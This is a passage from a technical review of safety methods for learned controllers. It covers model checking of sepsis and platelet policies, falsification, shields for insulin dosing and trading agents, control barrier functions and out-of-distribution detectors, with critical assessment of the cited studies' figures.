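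Gross tested which features the network used by removing each in turn and recalculating survival. Removing the feature for the fluid dose from the previous four hours reduced survival the most, and a separate test ranked it as the most important feature in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail in a hospital where doctors use different doses.

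A less worrying explanation is that the network may have used the previous dose as a convenient way to tell clusters apart, since it only had to match a fixed list of states to a fixed list of actions. Either way, the policy would be unreliable for patients whose previous dose doesn't fit the usual pattern, and its perfect score doesn't reveal this.

A reviewer could use the same method to examine the unsafe choices that Festor and colleagues counted. Gross suggests asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but doesn't report the answer.

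### What the sepsis proof leaves out

The figure of 0.8751 is exact only for the clustered model, because the checker calculates probabilities from that model whether or not it is accurate. Two patients in the same cluster may need different treatment, and the model ignores any history that the cluster doesn't capture. The records date from 2001 to 2012, and hidden confounding may have given the model the wrong effect for some treatments.

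The transition probabilities are also estimates. If doctors chose an action 25 times in some state and its true survival rate is 80%, the recorded rate will typically be off by √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points. In each state, the model checker selects the action that looks best, which favours actions that were lucky in the records, just as a trading firm favours lucky strategies when it picks the best of 100 backtests. The upper limit is therefore probably too high even for patients like those in the records. The ICU-Sepsis paper warns against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

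### Running out of platelets

Model checking should be more reliable for processes simpler than the human body. Hospitals need platelets for patients with bleeding or cancer, but platelets expire after about five days, so a blood bank must avoid both shortages and waste. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) verified a learned ordering policy for a model of a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. The policy sets the order size based on the day of the week, pending orders and the age of the stock.

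The policy had a 2.9% probability of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or 100 days at two steps a day. At the same rate, the risk would be about 10% a year. In about half of the cases where platelets ran out, stock stayed at five units or more until a single day's demand emptied it, so an alarm for stock below five units would have given staff no warning. An average reward would not show the probability of running out or the share of cases that such an alarm would miss.

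The study also shows how far a learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. The full model has 1,684,220 states, and the checker still found the lowest achievable probability of running out, about 3 in 10 billion. The comparison may be unfair, because the network was trained to limit waste as well as shortages, while the checker probably minimised only the risk of a shortage. Even so, a gap this large should prompt the developers to retrain the network. It also raises the question of why they need a network when the checker can produce a better policy itself.

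Gross argues that the checker will be unable to analyse every possible policy in larger models. The trained policy reaches only 5,209 states, less than 1% of the full model, so engineers could still verify a trained policy in those cases.

The result depends on the assumption that demand follows a Poisson distribution, in which requests arrive independently at a known average rate for each day. But a major accident creates many requests at once, and if such days are more common than the model allows, the true risk will be higher than 2.9%.

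### Searching for failures when proof is out of reach

*Falsification* is a search for conditions that make the controller fail. An engineer chooses a score that measures how close a simulation came to failure, and a search program varies the conditions to lower it. For the insulin controller, the score could be the day's lowest glucose minus 54 mg/dL. Suppose an ordinary day scores 26, delaying lunch after the user has announced it lowers the score to 8, and adding an hour of exercise lowers it to −5. The search has then found a failure that random testing might have taken thousands of simulated days to find.

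Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) combined this approach with model checking in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. They grouped recorded states into a small graph, checked it with the model checker Storm, and then searched for failures the checker had missed. They tested two navigation tasks and a simulated insulin task with a dose every ten minutes.

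The model checker found between 5 and 11 violations in each task. In the navigation tasks, the search found 94 and 86, with a budget of 100 simulated runs each. On the insulin task, DRLFuzz, an existing search method, found 100. The checker missed so many partly because the graph was a poor copy of the policy. In the insulin task, the graph preserved the policy's action in only 37% of its states, so the checker was mostly analysing a different controller.

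The team also added a shield to the navigation policies. The checker then found no violations, but the search still found 63 violations in one policy and 57 in the other. An engineer relying on the checker alone would have approved both policies.

The program counted a violation when a second network predicted high risk, not when the simulated patient came to harm. It also altered states directly to make them unusual, so it may have created combinations of glucose, insulin and food that no patient could have. Engineers should replay each failure from a realistic starting point before they change the controller. Because the search deliberately looks for bad cases, 94 violations in 100 runs doesn't mean a failure rate of 94%, and finding no violations wouldn't show that failures are rare.

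### Proofs about a trading agent's own software

A trading firm can prove some properties without modelling the market, because they depend only on the firm's own records and actions. For example, the agent must never buy more than the customer's 100,000 shares. Let B be the shares bought and O the shares in outstanding orders. The proof checks that every possible event keeps B + O at or below 100,000:

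- **New order for q shares:** the software sends it only if B + O + q is at most 100,000.
- **Completed trade for f shares:** B rises by f and O falls by f, so the sum doesn't change.
- **Confirmed cancellation of c shares:** O falls by c, so the sum falls.

The limit therefore holds for any network, any prices and any sequence of trades. Writing out the proof also exposes a common mistake. Suppose the agent has bought 99,000 shares, has an order for 1,000 outstanding, and sends a request to cancel that order. If the software immediately subtracts the 1,000 shares from the outstanding total O, it allows a new order for 1,000. If the exchange fills the old order before the cancellation arrives and then fills the new one, the customer ends up with 101,000 shares, 1,000 over the limit. The proof works only if the software waits for the exchange to confirm the cancellation before reducing O.

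The firm can prove in a similar way that the agent never sends more than 60 orders a minute. The software stores the times of the last 60 orders and refuses a new order if the oldest is less than a minute old. The proof assumes that the clock never runs backwards and that no other program can send orders for the agent.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes using an AI model to translate a firm's written rules into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean would then have to prove that each order obeys the rules before the order could go out. One such rule forbids any trade above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. The paper reports no trial with a trading system, and its figure of five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of access-control software. If the AI model translates a rule wrongly, Lean will enforce the wrong rule. For a simple limit on size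 or capital, a few lines of ordinary code that a person has checked would do the same job with less to go wrong.

### Proofs about exchanges and pricing formulas

Researchers have also verified the software that matches buyers with sellers. *Formal verification of trading in financial markets* (2019) describes a case at NYSE Arca, a US exchange, in which the matching program did not meet its specification. It adds that regulators' guidelines are usually incomplete as specifications and may contradict each other.

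*Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets* (2020) proves properties of the matching that exchanges perform before the market opens, when everyone trades at one price. Suppose two buyers will pay up to $10 and $6, and two sellers will accept at least $5 and $9. Only one trade is possible at a single price, but if each pair can have its own price, the $10 buyer can trade with the $9 seller and the $6 buyer with the $5 seller. An exchange that wants both a single price and the most trades therefore has to define "most", and a formal proof can't be written without that definition.

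*Double Auctions* (2024) extends this line of work with about 450 lemmas and theorems, and extracts working programs from the proofs. Continuous trading during the day is harder to verify because orders keep arriving and come in more types. A verified exchange can help a trading firm, since the firm's own proofs assume that the exchange reports trades correctly, but the exchange's proofs don't cover the firm's decisions.

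Proofs about prices always start from an assumed market. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) contains 804 results, including theorems about hedging an option by trading the underlying share. The library lists what each result leaves out, which is good practice for any safety case. A standard hedging theorem assumes that the share price moves without jumps and that trading is continuous and has no costs, so an agent that follows the hedging formula perfectly can still lose money when the price jumps overnight.

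### Why the market itself resists proof

The same problem affects the earlier requirement that the hedging agent's unhedged exposure never exceed 10,000 shares. Suppose the agent holds options whose value moves like 100,000 shares and has hedged them completely. A sudden price change can make the options move like 120,000 shares. The exposure is then 20,000 shares before the agent can trade, so no proof about the agent's software can show that exposure will always stay within the limit.

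| Property | Can the firm prove it? | What the proof assumes, or why there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Bought plus outstanding shares never above the order | Yes | The exchange reports trades and cancellations correctly |
| At most 60 new orders a minute | Yes | The clock is correct and every order passes through the check |
| Unhedged exposure never above 10,000 shares | Only for limited price moves | A price jump changes the exposure before the agent can trade |
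| Average cost within three cents of the arrival price | No | It depends on future prices |
| Other traders never exploit the agent's pattern | No | It depends on how they learn and react |

A faster model checker wouldn't help with the last two rows, because model checking needs every transition to have a probability that stays fixed while the agent operates. Insulin lowers glucose by roughly the same process from day to day, whatever policy the pump uses. But other traders change their behaviour in response to the agent, so no fixed set of probabilities describes them.

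A firm can still use a model checker or a falsifier to check its agent against simulated traders. This can reveal weaknesses worth fixing, such as the agent losing control of its costs when a simulated rival copies its orders. But a pass shows only that the agent can cope with those particular rivals.

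## Blocking unsafe actions while the controller runs

Engineers who can't prove in advance that a policy is safe can still add a *shield*, a component that checks each proposed action before it takes effect and replaces or penalises those that fail. The clamp that caps an insulin dose is a very simple shield. More elaborate shields calculate an action's possible consequences, so they can block a dose that looks harmless now but would cause low glucose an hour later.

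### Why a limit met in training can fail in use

Many developers try to make the policy itself safe during training. They give each step a cost as well as a reward, where the cost measures harm such as low glucose, and solve this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many runs, and d is the highest average cost the developers will accept. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ while the average cost is above d. The penalty adjusts automatically, unlike the fixed one Festor and colleagues used for the AI Clinician.

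The limit applies to an average, which can hide individual failures, as it did in the delivery vehicle tests. The average also covers only the patients in the training simulator. Suppose a policy trains on a patient whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, and learns to give two units at a reading of 200 mg/dL. That dose brings the patient down to 100, but it would bring a patient whose glucose falls by 80 mg/dL per unit down to 40, which is dangerously low.

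### Eight algorithms tested on new patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured this failure in a diabetes simulator. It has 30 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults, and can simulate type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. Every five minutes the policy can recommend a meal or a bolus (a single dose of insulin on top of a fixed background supply). The simulator's own safety rules block a bolus if glucose reads below 70 mg/dL, if the last bolus was less than an hour ago, or if the patient has already had eight that day.

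The team trained policies with eight algorithms designed to keep cost within a limit. For each age group and type of diabetes, they trained a policy on one patient for 5 million steps, then ran it for seven simulated days on the nine other patients in the age group.

| Algorithm | How it enforces the limit | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
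| CPO | Solves a constrained problem at each update | 87.3% | 76.7% | −10.6 |
| FOCOPS | Solves a similar problem with a cheaper method | 88.1% | 75.4% | −12.7 |
| CUP | Improves the reward, then moves back towards the limit | 89.4% | 77.7% | −11.7 |
| PCPO | Improves the reward, then moves back towards the limit | 36.7% | 38.8% | +2.0 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 84.9% | 74.5% | −10.5 |
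| PPO-Lag | Adjustable penalty | 85.3% | 75.2% | −10.1 |
| TRPO-Lag | Adjustable penalty | 82.8% | 74.4% | −8.4 |
| RCPO | Adjustable penalty | 83.0% | 74.1% | −8.9 |

Time in range was 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points lower on new patients than on the training patient for seven of the eight algorithms, a loss of two to three hours a day. The team's example of an acceptable standard was time in range above 80% and a score below 5 on a risk index that combines low and high readings. All seven met both limits on the training patient, but none met either limit on the new patients. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, was an exception only because its training failed, and it kept even the training patient in range just 37% of the time.

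Training on a single patient makes this a harsh test. The team chose this setup to represent a developer with little patient data, and training on a wider range of patients would probably narrow the gap. The results are a poor guide to how much a commercial controller would deteriorate, but they show that meeting a safety limit in training is weak evidence that a controller will meet it for other patients.

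### A shield that forecasts each action

Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two ways of connecting a shield. A post-shield replaces the policy's unsafe actions before they reach the patient. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. If a post-shield operates during training, the software should credit the reward to the replacement action, because otherwise the network could learn to associate the reward with its own unsafe proposal.

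The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested changes the probabilities with which a trained policy picks its actions, so it needs no retraining. It relies on a second network that forecasts glucose for up to two hours. This network has learned a set of typical glucose curves. For a new patient, the software finds the mixture of curves that best fits the patient's recent data and uses the same mixture for the forecast. The shield then applies these rules:

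| Glucose reading (mg/dL) | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Below 60 | Promotes 15 g of carbohydrate and penalises every bolus |
| 60 to just under 80 | Makes no forecasts |
| 80 or above | Forecasts the policy's likeliest boluses with every meal size, and penalises a combination if glucose would fall below 80 or rise above a threshold set below 180 |
| 70 to 180 | Also penalises all but the two lowest bolus levels |

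The next table shows the percentage-point change in time in range for new patients. The figure in brackets is the change in glucose variability (the standard deviation divided by the mean), where a rise means less stable glucose.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 (−2.6) | +13.5 (−6.7) | +5.2 (−2.8) |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 (−4.3) | +3.5 (−0.4) | +5.4 (−1.5) |
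| CUP | −0.2 (−0.7) | +4.2 (+0.5) | +3.7 (−3.9) |
| PCPO | −0.1 (−3.6) | +2.0 (−0.1) | +2.9 (−0.5) |
| CRPO | +7.8 (−1.2) | +8.0 (0.0) | +11.8 (−7.3) |
| PPO-Lag | +8.1 (−3.2) | +14.2 (−5.5) | +4.5 (+4.4) |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.8 (−0.4) | +4.1 (−0.8) | +0.7 (+5.5) |
| RCPO | +6.9 (−3.9) | +12.7 (−0.8) | +0.9 (+5.0) |

The best gains, of about 14 points, are larger than the loss on new patients. Other figures in the table are less reliable. RCPO's gain of 12.7 points comes from three training runs whose shielded results had a standard deviation of 10 points. CRPO's gain of 11.8 points has a reported spread of zero, which suggests it may come from a single run. The paper also gives the average gain for type 1 diabetes as 6.08 points, but the eight results average 4.5, or about 6.1 without the two failures, CUP and PCPO.

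The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the rule against large boluses when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. That rule needs no forecast, so a simpler shield might achieve some of the same gain.

When simulated patients in a further test followed only half of the recommendations, the shield still raised time in range by 1.9 to 5.0 points. These results favour the shield because the team reported whichever penalty strength performed best. The forecasts made the software 33 to 41 times slower. That is tolerable with a decision every five minutes, but a trading agent that decides every second may need a much faster check.

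### Where shielding failed or made things worse

The shield did little for PCPO because it can only shift probability among actions the policy already considers. Without a pump, it also made glucose less stable for PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag and RCPO. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose sharply, and regard the instability as a necessary trade-off for avoiding dangerous lows. Their data partly support this. With TRPO-Lag, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0%, while that of high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. But 14.0% is still a poor result for a component meant mainly to prevent lows.

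Kwon and colleagues also tested a rule-based shield modelled on the safety features of commercial pumps. It forces the patient to take carbohydrate when glucose is below 70 mg/dL and blocks boluses when glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling. It forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 mg/dL and less than two units of insulin are still active. This shield worsened the risk index in 23 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. For PPO-Lag in type 1 diabetes, time in range fell from 78.7% to 73.2% and the risk index rose from 5.5 to 9.4. The team explains that a forced correction can push glucose too low, and the shield then forces carbohydrate intake, which sends glucose back up.

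However, in type 1 diabetes the rule-based shield led to fewer low-glucose events than the forecasting shield with all eight algorithms. For CPO, the rate was 12.4% without a shield, 5.5% with the forecasting shield and 1.8% with the rule-based shield. A developer who most needs to avoid lows could therefore start from the rule-based shield and try to reduce the highs it causes, for example by removing the forced correction dose.

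### The safety theorem and the actual shield

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about low glucose, using a limit of 70 mg/dL and a margin of 10 mg/dL. Suppose the shield permits only actions for which the lowest forecast glucose is at least 80 mg/dL. If the probability that the forecast is ever more than 10 mg/dL too high during the forecast period is at most p, then true glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL throughout that period with probability at least 1 − p. For example, if the lowest forecast is 83 and the forecast is 10 too high, true glucose is 73.

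The proof is sound, but the team never measured p. They set the margin at about twice the forecasting network's typical error of 4.4 mg/dL in one test. In another test, on unseen patients, the average error exceeded 10 mg/dL in five of nine groups and was 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With average errors that large, forecasts are probably often more than 10 mg/dL too high. Fitting the mixture of curves to each patient reduced the error by only 1% to 10%.

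The shield also only makes unsafe actions less likely, whereas the theorem assumes it forbids them. It subtracts a penalty of 5, 10 or 15 from an unsafe action's score. A penalty of 5 makes the action about 148 (e⁵) times less likely relative to actions with no penalty. Suppose the policy gives an unsafe dose a probability of 99.9% and a safe one 0.1%. After a penalty of 5, the unsafe dose still has a probability of 87%. A penalty of 15 would reduce it to 0.03%. If every available action fails the check, they all receive the same penalty and their probabilities don't change. The shield checks only the policy's most likely boluses, so penalising all of them makes the unchecked boluses more likely.

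The forecasts stop when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where the patient is closest to harm. Kwon and colleagues found that a little noise in this range made the shield repeatedly recommend rescue carbohydrate. The check couldn't have helped there anyway, because the forecast period includes the present, so every action fails when glucose is already below 80. In this range the patient depends on the learned policy, the rule against large boluses, and the simulator's refusal to deliver a bolus below 70, none of which the theorem covers.

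### Small risks add up over a day

Even if the theorem applied fully, its guarantee would cover only one decision at a time. Suppose the error probability p for each decision is 5%, errors are independent, and each error leads to low glucose. A patient who receives the maximum of eight boluses a day would then have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one episode of low glucose that day. If all 288 daily decisions carried this risk, an episode would be almost certain, with an average of 14 errors a day.

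Real errors aren't independent, because forecasts made five minutes apart cover nearly the same two hours. If each two-hour period had a single, independent 5% chance of error, the daily risk would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. An engineer can avoid guessing how errors are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the individual chances. With 288 forecasts a day, guaranteeing a daily risk of at most 5% this way requires an error rate per forecast of at most 0.05 / 288, or about 1 in 5,800. Confirming such a low rate would take far more test data than confirming 5%.

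A shield that calculates risk over several steps can have a similar problem. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, action A is safe, action B has a 10% chance of disaster, and the shield must keep the total risk over four steps to at most 10%. The shield permits B at every step, because the policy could choose A from then on and stay within 10%. But a policy that chooses B all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%. The shield could track the risk already taken and permit B only once, but such shields are harder to compute and tend to be overcautious.

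### Finding the nearest permitted trade

A *control barrier function* is a formula h that measures how far the system is from a limit. It is positive inside the safe region, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The shield allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(present state)

where α is more than 0 and at most 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the system stays in the safe region.

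Suppose a trading agent may hold at most 1,000 shares and holds 900. Then h = 1,000 − 900 = 100. With α = 0.5, h must stay at or above 50 after the next trade, so if the policy proposes to buy 200 shares, the shield cuts the purchase to 50. The next purchase could then be at most 25 shares, and the one after that 12. With α = 1, the agent could buy all 100 at once, as with an ordinary cap. A smaller α slows the agent earlier, which helps when an action keeps having effects after the controller stops, as an insulin dose does.

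The shield finds the replacement by solving a small optimisation problem. It minimises (u − 200)² subject to 1,000 − (900 + u) ≥ 50, where u is the number of shares to buy, which gives u = 50. For a single limit this is just a clamp, but the same method works when several trades share a limit. If the policy's proposed trades are to buy 200 units of one instrument and 100 of another, and the total may not exceed 200, the nearest permitted pair is 150 and 50. If changes to the second trade are weighted four times as heavily, the shield minimises (u₁ − 200)² + 4(u₂ − 100)², which gives 120 and 80.

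The shield also needs a margin for anything its model of the next state leaves out. If late trade reports could make the true position up to 20 shares larger than the software calculates, the predicted h must be at least 70 instead of 50, and the agent may buy only 30 shares.

### Tail-Safe hedging

*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) applies this method to an agent that hedges positions linked to the S&P 500 share index and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. The agent is trained to reduce its average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, and the shield then adjusts each trade it proposes. Besides applying barrier functions, the shield limits the remaining exposure, the size of each trade, and the change from one trade to the next, and it blocks trades that go against a set of market signals. For every change, the software records which limits applied and how close each one was, so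 a risk manager can see why the agent traded less than it proposed.

Zhang reports that the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes improved compared with a baseline that used only the optimisation, while typical results stayed similar. No hard limits were violated when the optimisation could satisfy all of them, which is almost true by definition because it returns only trades that satisfy the limits. The paper presents its results as charts and a table of arrows. It gives no figures for the tail losses or for how often a permitted trade existed, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

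In a comparison of variants, an agent that used the shield but trained on average profit still obeyed the hard limits, but its worst losses weren't consistently as small. The shield therefore enforced the limits, but keeping the worst losses small also depended on the training objective.

All the tests used synthetic markets. Zhang generated share prices and volatilities from standard mathematical models and simulated the order book with ABIDES or a simpler substitute. The paper's stated omissions include news, sudden regime changes, price jumps, and attempts by other traders to exploit the agent.

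### When no permitted action exists

Sometimes no trade satisfies every limit. In the earlier hedging example, a price jump left the agent with an exposure of 20,000 shares, twice its limit. If the agent may trade at most 5,000 shares at a time, no permitted trade can bring its exposure back within the limit. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement, choosing the least risky action, or taking a predefined action such as landing a drone. A firm could also switch to a simpler controller.

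Zhang's optimisation can break the barrier conditions at a high penalty, and the software logs each event. Zhang states that the safety guarantee doesn't hold in these cases and describes them as rare in the synthetic tests. The training reward also penalises such events, which may teach the agent to avoid them but doesn't make the order it is about to send any safer. Proposed operating rules would shrink later trades, alert the risk team and freeze the agent's trade size if the problem continues.

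The limits on exposure and trade size have no such release, and neither does the rule about market signals, so the optimisation can still fail to find an answer. As printed, the signal rule requires every trade to agree with each signal by at least a small positive amount. If two signals point in opposite directions, no trade can pass. Doing nothing also fails, because a trade of zero doesn't agree with any signal. A reviewer should check that doing nothing is always available when it is safe, and test what the software does when it isn't.

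### What a trading shield cannot limit

In Zhang's market model, the agent's next position is its current position plus its trade, so a shield that controls the trade also controls the position. The position's value changes by the number of shares held times the change in price, and the shield does not control the price.

Suppose an agent holds its maximum of 1,000 shares when the stock closes at $50, and bad news makes the stock open at $40. The agent loses $10,000 without breaking any limit. A rule to sell at $48 wouldn't prevent this loss, because the price fell from $50 to $40 with no trades in between. The firm can set the position limit by assuming a worst overnight price drop. If it assumes 10%, a limit of 1,000 shares keeps the loss to $5,000, but the 20% drop in this example doubles that loss.

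A shield can also enforce the limit on orders per minute, but that doesn't cap the loss on shares the agent already holds.

As Zhang also notes, a barrier function can express a cap on accumulated losses, but the proof assumes that every unexpected change is smaller than a known bound, and a large enough price gap breaks that assumption. The firm should treat such a cap as a signal to reduce trading, and keep enough capital for losses beyond it. Limits on position size and order rate are still worthwhile because they stop a faulty agent from greatly increasing losses in a bad market, and regulators require some of them.

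### What different shields must know

A logic-based shield requires a model of every possible outcome of each action, but not the probabilities of those outcomes. The engineer marks the unsafe states, then works backwards to find every state from which the system could end up in one whatever the controller does. The shield permits only actions that cannot lead to any of these states. Its guarantee is absolute within the model, but it treats a one-in-a-billion event the same as a common one.

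A probabilistic shield also needs the probability of each outcome, a time horizon and an acceptable risk. Könighofer and colleagues compared several risk limits for a simulated delivery drone that wind could blow off course. With no risk allowed, the drone took a long route around the buildings and earned less reward. With risk limits of 3% and 5% over 20 steps, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from them. It learned faster and earned more reward than a drone with no shield, although it had some collisions during training.

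| Shield | What it must know | What it can guarantee | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-based | Every possible outcome of each action | No violation, if the model is complete | Blocks useful actions or leaves none |
| Probabilistic | Outcomes and their probabilities | A limit on risk over a set time, if the shield also tracks the risk already taken | Wrong probabilities |
| Forecast-based, as in the diabetes study | How often and how far the forecast is wrong | A limit on risk for each decision | Larger errors on new patients |

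*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that starts with cautious assumptions and relaxes them as the system runs. In one example, a train must stop before a fixed point, but the controller doesn't know exactly how strong the brakes are. Stopping from speed v with braking strength b takes a distance of v² / 2b. At 20 metres per second, the train needs 400 metres if b could be as low as 0.5 metres per second squared, but only 200 metres if b is at least 1. The shield starts from the weakest possible brakes and lets the train continue for longer before braking as measurements raise the lower bound on b.

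The engineers prove in advance that the rule is safe for any correct bounds. While the train runs, the software only has to update the bounds, using statistical methods that also come with a proof. Because the measurements contain noise, the overall guarantee holds only with a certain probability. Feng and colleagues also cover quantities that change, such as the slope of the track, by widening an old bound as the train moves away from where the measurement was taken.

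An insulin shield could use the same idea, although their examples don't include one. Suppose a unit of insulin might lower a new patient's glucose by as much as 80 mg/dL. At a reading of 150, the shield would allow (150 − 70) / 80 = 1 unit of active insulin beyond the background dose. If a week of data showed that the drop was at most 60 mg/dL per unit, the shield could allow 1.33 units. The bound would have to widen again over time, because illness or exercise can change how strongly insulin works.

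Neither kind of knowledge is easy to obtain for the sepsis adviser. A logic-based shield would have to allow for so many possible patient reactions that it might block every treatment. A probabilistic shield could take its probabilities from hospital records, but hidden confounding could make vasopressors look more dangerous than they are. The shield could then block them for a patient whose blood pressure was collapsing.

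## Detecting conditions the policy was not trained for

Proofs, test results and shields are reliable only while their assumptions about the patient or market hold. For example, if a patient starts taking steroids, which weaken the effect of insulin, a shield's forecasts can quickly become wrong. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) detector looks for conditions that differ from those in the training data. It scores each moment and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so that the system can switch to a simpler controller.

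### Faulty readings, changed responses and slow drift

*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which corrupt what the controller observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the world responds to its actions.

False glucose readings are a common sensory anomaly. *What was new at the 2023 American Diabetes Association meeting?* reports that 17% of 268 hospital patients had at least one false sensor reading below 70 mg/dL. A reading of 65 isn't unusual in itself, so a detector that checks only the value would miss the error. A sudden fall from 120 when little insulin is active is a better clue.

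Steroids cause a semantic anomaly, in which every reading may be correct. The controller can mask the change by giving more insulin, which keeps glucose near its usual level, so only the combination of ordinary glucose and unusually large doses reveals it. In a market, prices and volumes can stay within their usual ranges while other traders react more strongly to each order. *When Valid Signals Fail* (2026) attributes shifts between training and live trading to changes in the wider economy.

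Both kinds of anomaly can also develop slowly. If a sensor's error grows by 1 mg/dL a day, no single day looks strange, and a detector that engineers refit every week on recent data will come to treat the error as normal.

A policy can also reach unfamiliar conditions even when its environment has not changed. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) treat states that the policy rarely visited in training, such as very high speeds in a simulated pendulum, as out-of-distribution.

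### How the main detectors calculate a score

| Detector | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) | Assumes that normal data form a single oval cloud |
| Density | −log p(x) | Works poorly with many measurements |
| Reconstruction error | Squared difference between x and its reconstruction | May reconstruct unfamiliar data well |
| Ensemble disagreement | Variance of several models' predictions | The models can agree and be wrong |
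| Prediction error | Squared difference between the outcome and the nearest prediction | Needs an accurate model of normal behaviour |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k) | Can miss brief faults |

In the *Mahalanobis distance*, x is the current set of measurements, μ is their average in training, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they move together. Suppose a share's volatility and the gap between its buying and selling prices have a correlation of 0.8. The score is 4.4 if both are two standard deviations above average, but 40 if volatility is two above and the gap is two below, even though each measurement is equally far from its average in both cases.

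A *density* detector estimates p(x), how common similar measurements were in training, and can handle data that form several clusters. If a share trades heavily at the open and close and lightly at midday, its average volume may rarely occur, but the Mahalanobis distance would treat that volume as perfectly normal.

A *reconstruction* detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the measurements and then rebuilds them. Because engineers train it only on normal data, it should rebuild unfamiliar data badly.

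The next two methods predict what will happen. Suppose five models forecast that a patient's glucose in an hour will be 138, 139, 140, 141 and 142 mg/dL. The *ensemble disagreement*, measured as the variance of these forecasts, is only 2. If the patient is on steroids and glucose reaches 175, the *prediction error*, measured from the closest forecast, is (175 − 142)² = 1,089. The disagreement is still 2 because it doesn't depend on the outcome. PEDM, a widely used detector that uses prediction error, samples many predictions from an ensemble and measures the error of the closest.

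*CUSUM* keeps a running total of forecast errors, so small errors add up if they persist. At each reading, it adds the latest error minus the usual average error and an allowance for ordinary noise. Suppose the usual average is 0, the allowance is 2, and the alarm threshold is 30. If steroids raise the average error to 5 mg/dL, the total grows by 3 at each reading and reaches the threshold after ten readings, or 50 minutes. A single reading that is 20 too high adds only 18, and the total then shrinks.

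### Eight detectors and nine faults

In July 2026, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple game in which a trained network lands a spacecraft. The study fitted each detector to 30 normal runs, then tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. A run lasts up to 500 steps and the fault starts at step 166, leaving at most 334 steps to detect it.

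The main measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen score from a faulty period is higher than a randomly chosen score from a normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average steps to alarm | Normal steps flagged when 95% of faulty steps are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
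| PEDM | 0.874 | 272 | 38% |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 49 | 38% |
| Density | 0.730 | 163 | 61% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 | 64% |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 | 67% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 | 74% |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 | 74% |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 | 81% |

The time-series detector summarises recent measurements by statistics such as their average, spread and slope. Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly similar runs move apart.

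The best detector easily identified random sensor noise, missing values and scrambled readings, with an AUROC of at least 0.998. Delayed observations were much harder to detect (AUROC 0.697) because an old observation looks normal. A trading firm would detect delayed prices more reliably by checking the time on each price, as the stale-price limit does. The hardest fault to detect (AUROC 0.636) changed the spacecraft's motion only when it fired its main engine. A fault that affects an insulin pump only on large doses could be similarly hard to detect.

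Small changes were also hard to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when every movement became 15% larger, compared with 0.927 when movements became 2.2 times as large. If the same held for patients, a modest change in insulin sensitivity could go unnoticed. But these results come from one game and one trained policy, so the ranking may not carry over to medicine or trading.

### Why a good ranking can give a late warning

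AUROC does not depend on an alarm threshold, but a working detector needs one. Suppose 999 of 1,000 normal scores lie between 1 and 10, one is 50, and all faulty scores lie between 20 and 40. The AUROC is 0.999. With a threshold of 15, the detector catches every fault immediately and gives one false alarm in 1,000 normal steps, but with a threshold above 50 it never raises an alarm.

PEDM was slow to raise alarms because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in a separate set of normal data, while most other detectors used a high percentile. On the main-engine fault, PEDM ranked best but didn't raise an alarm in any of the 20 runs.

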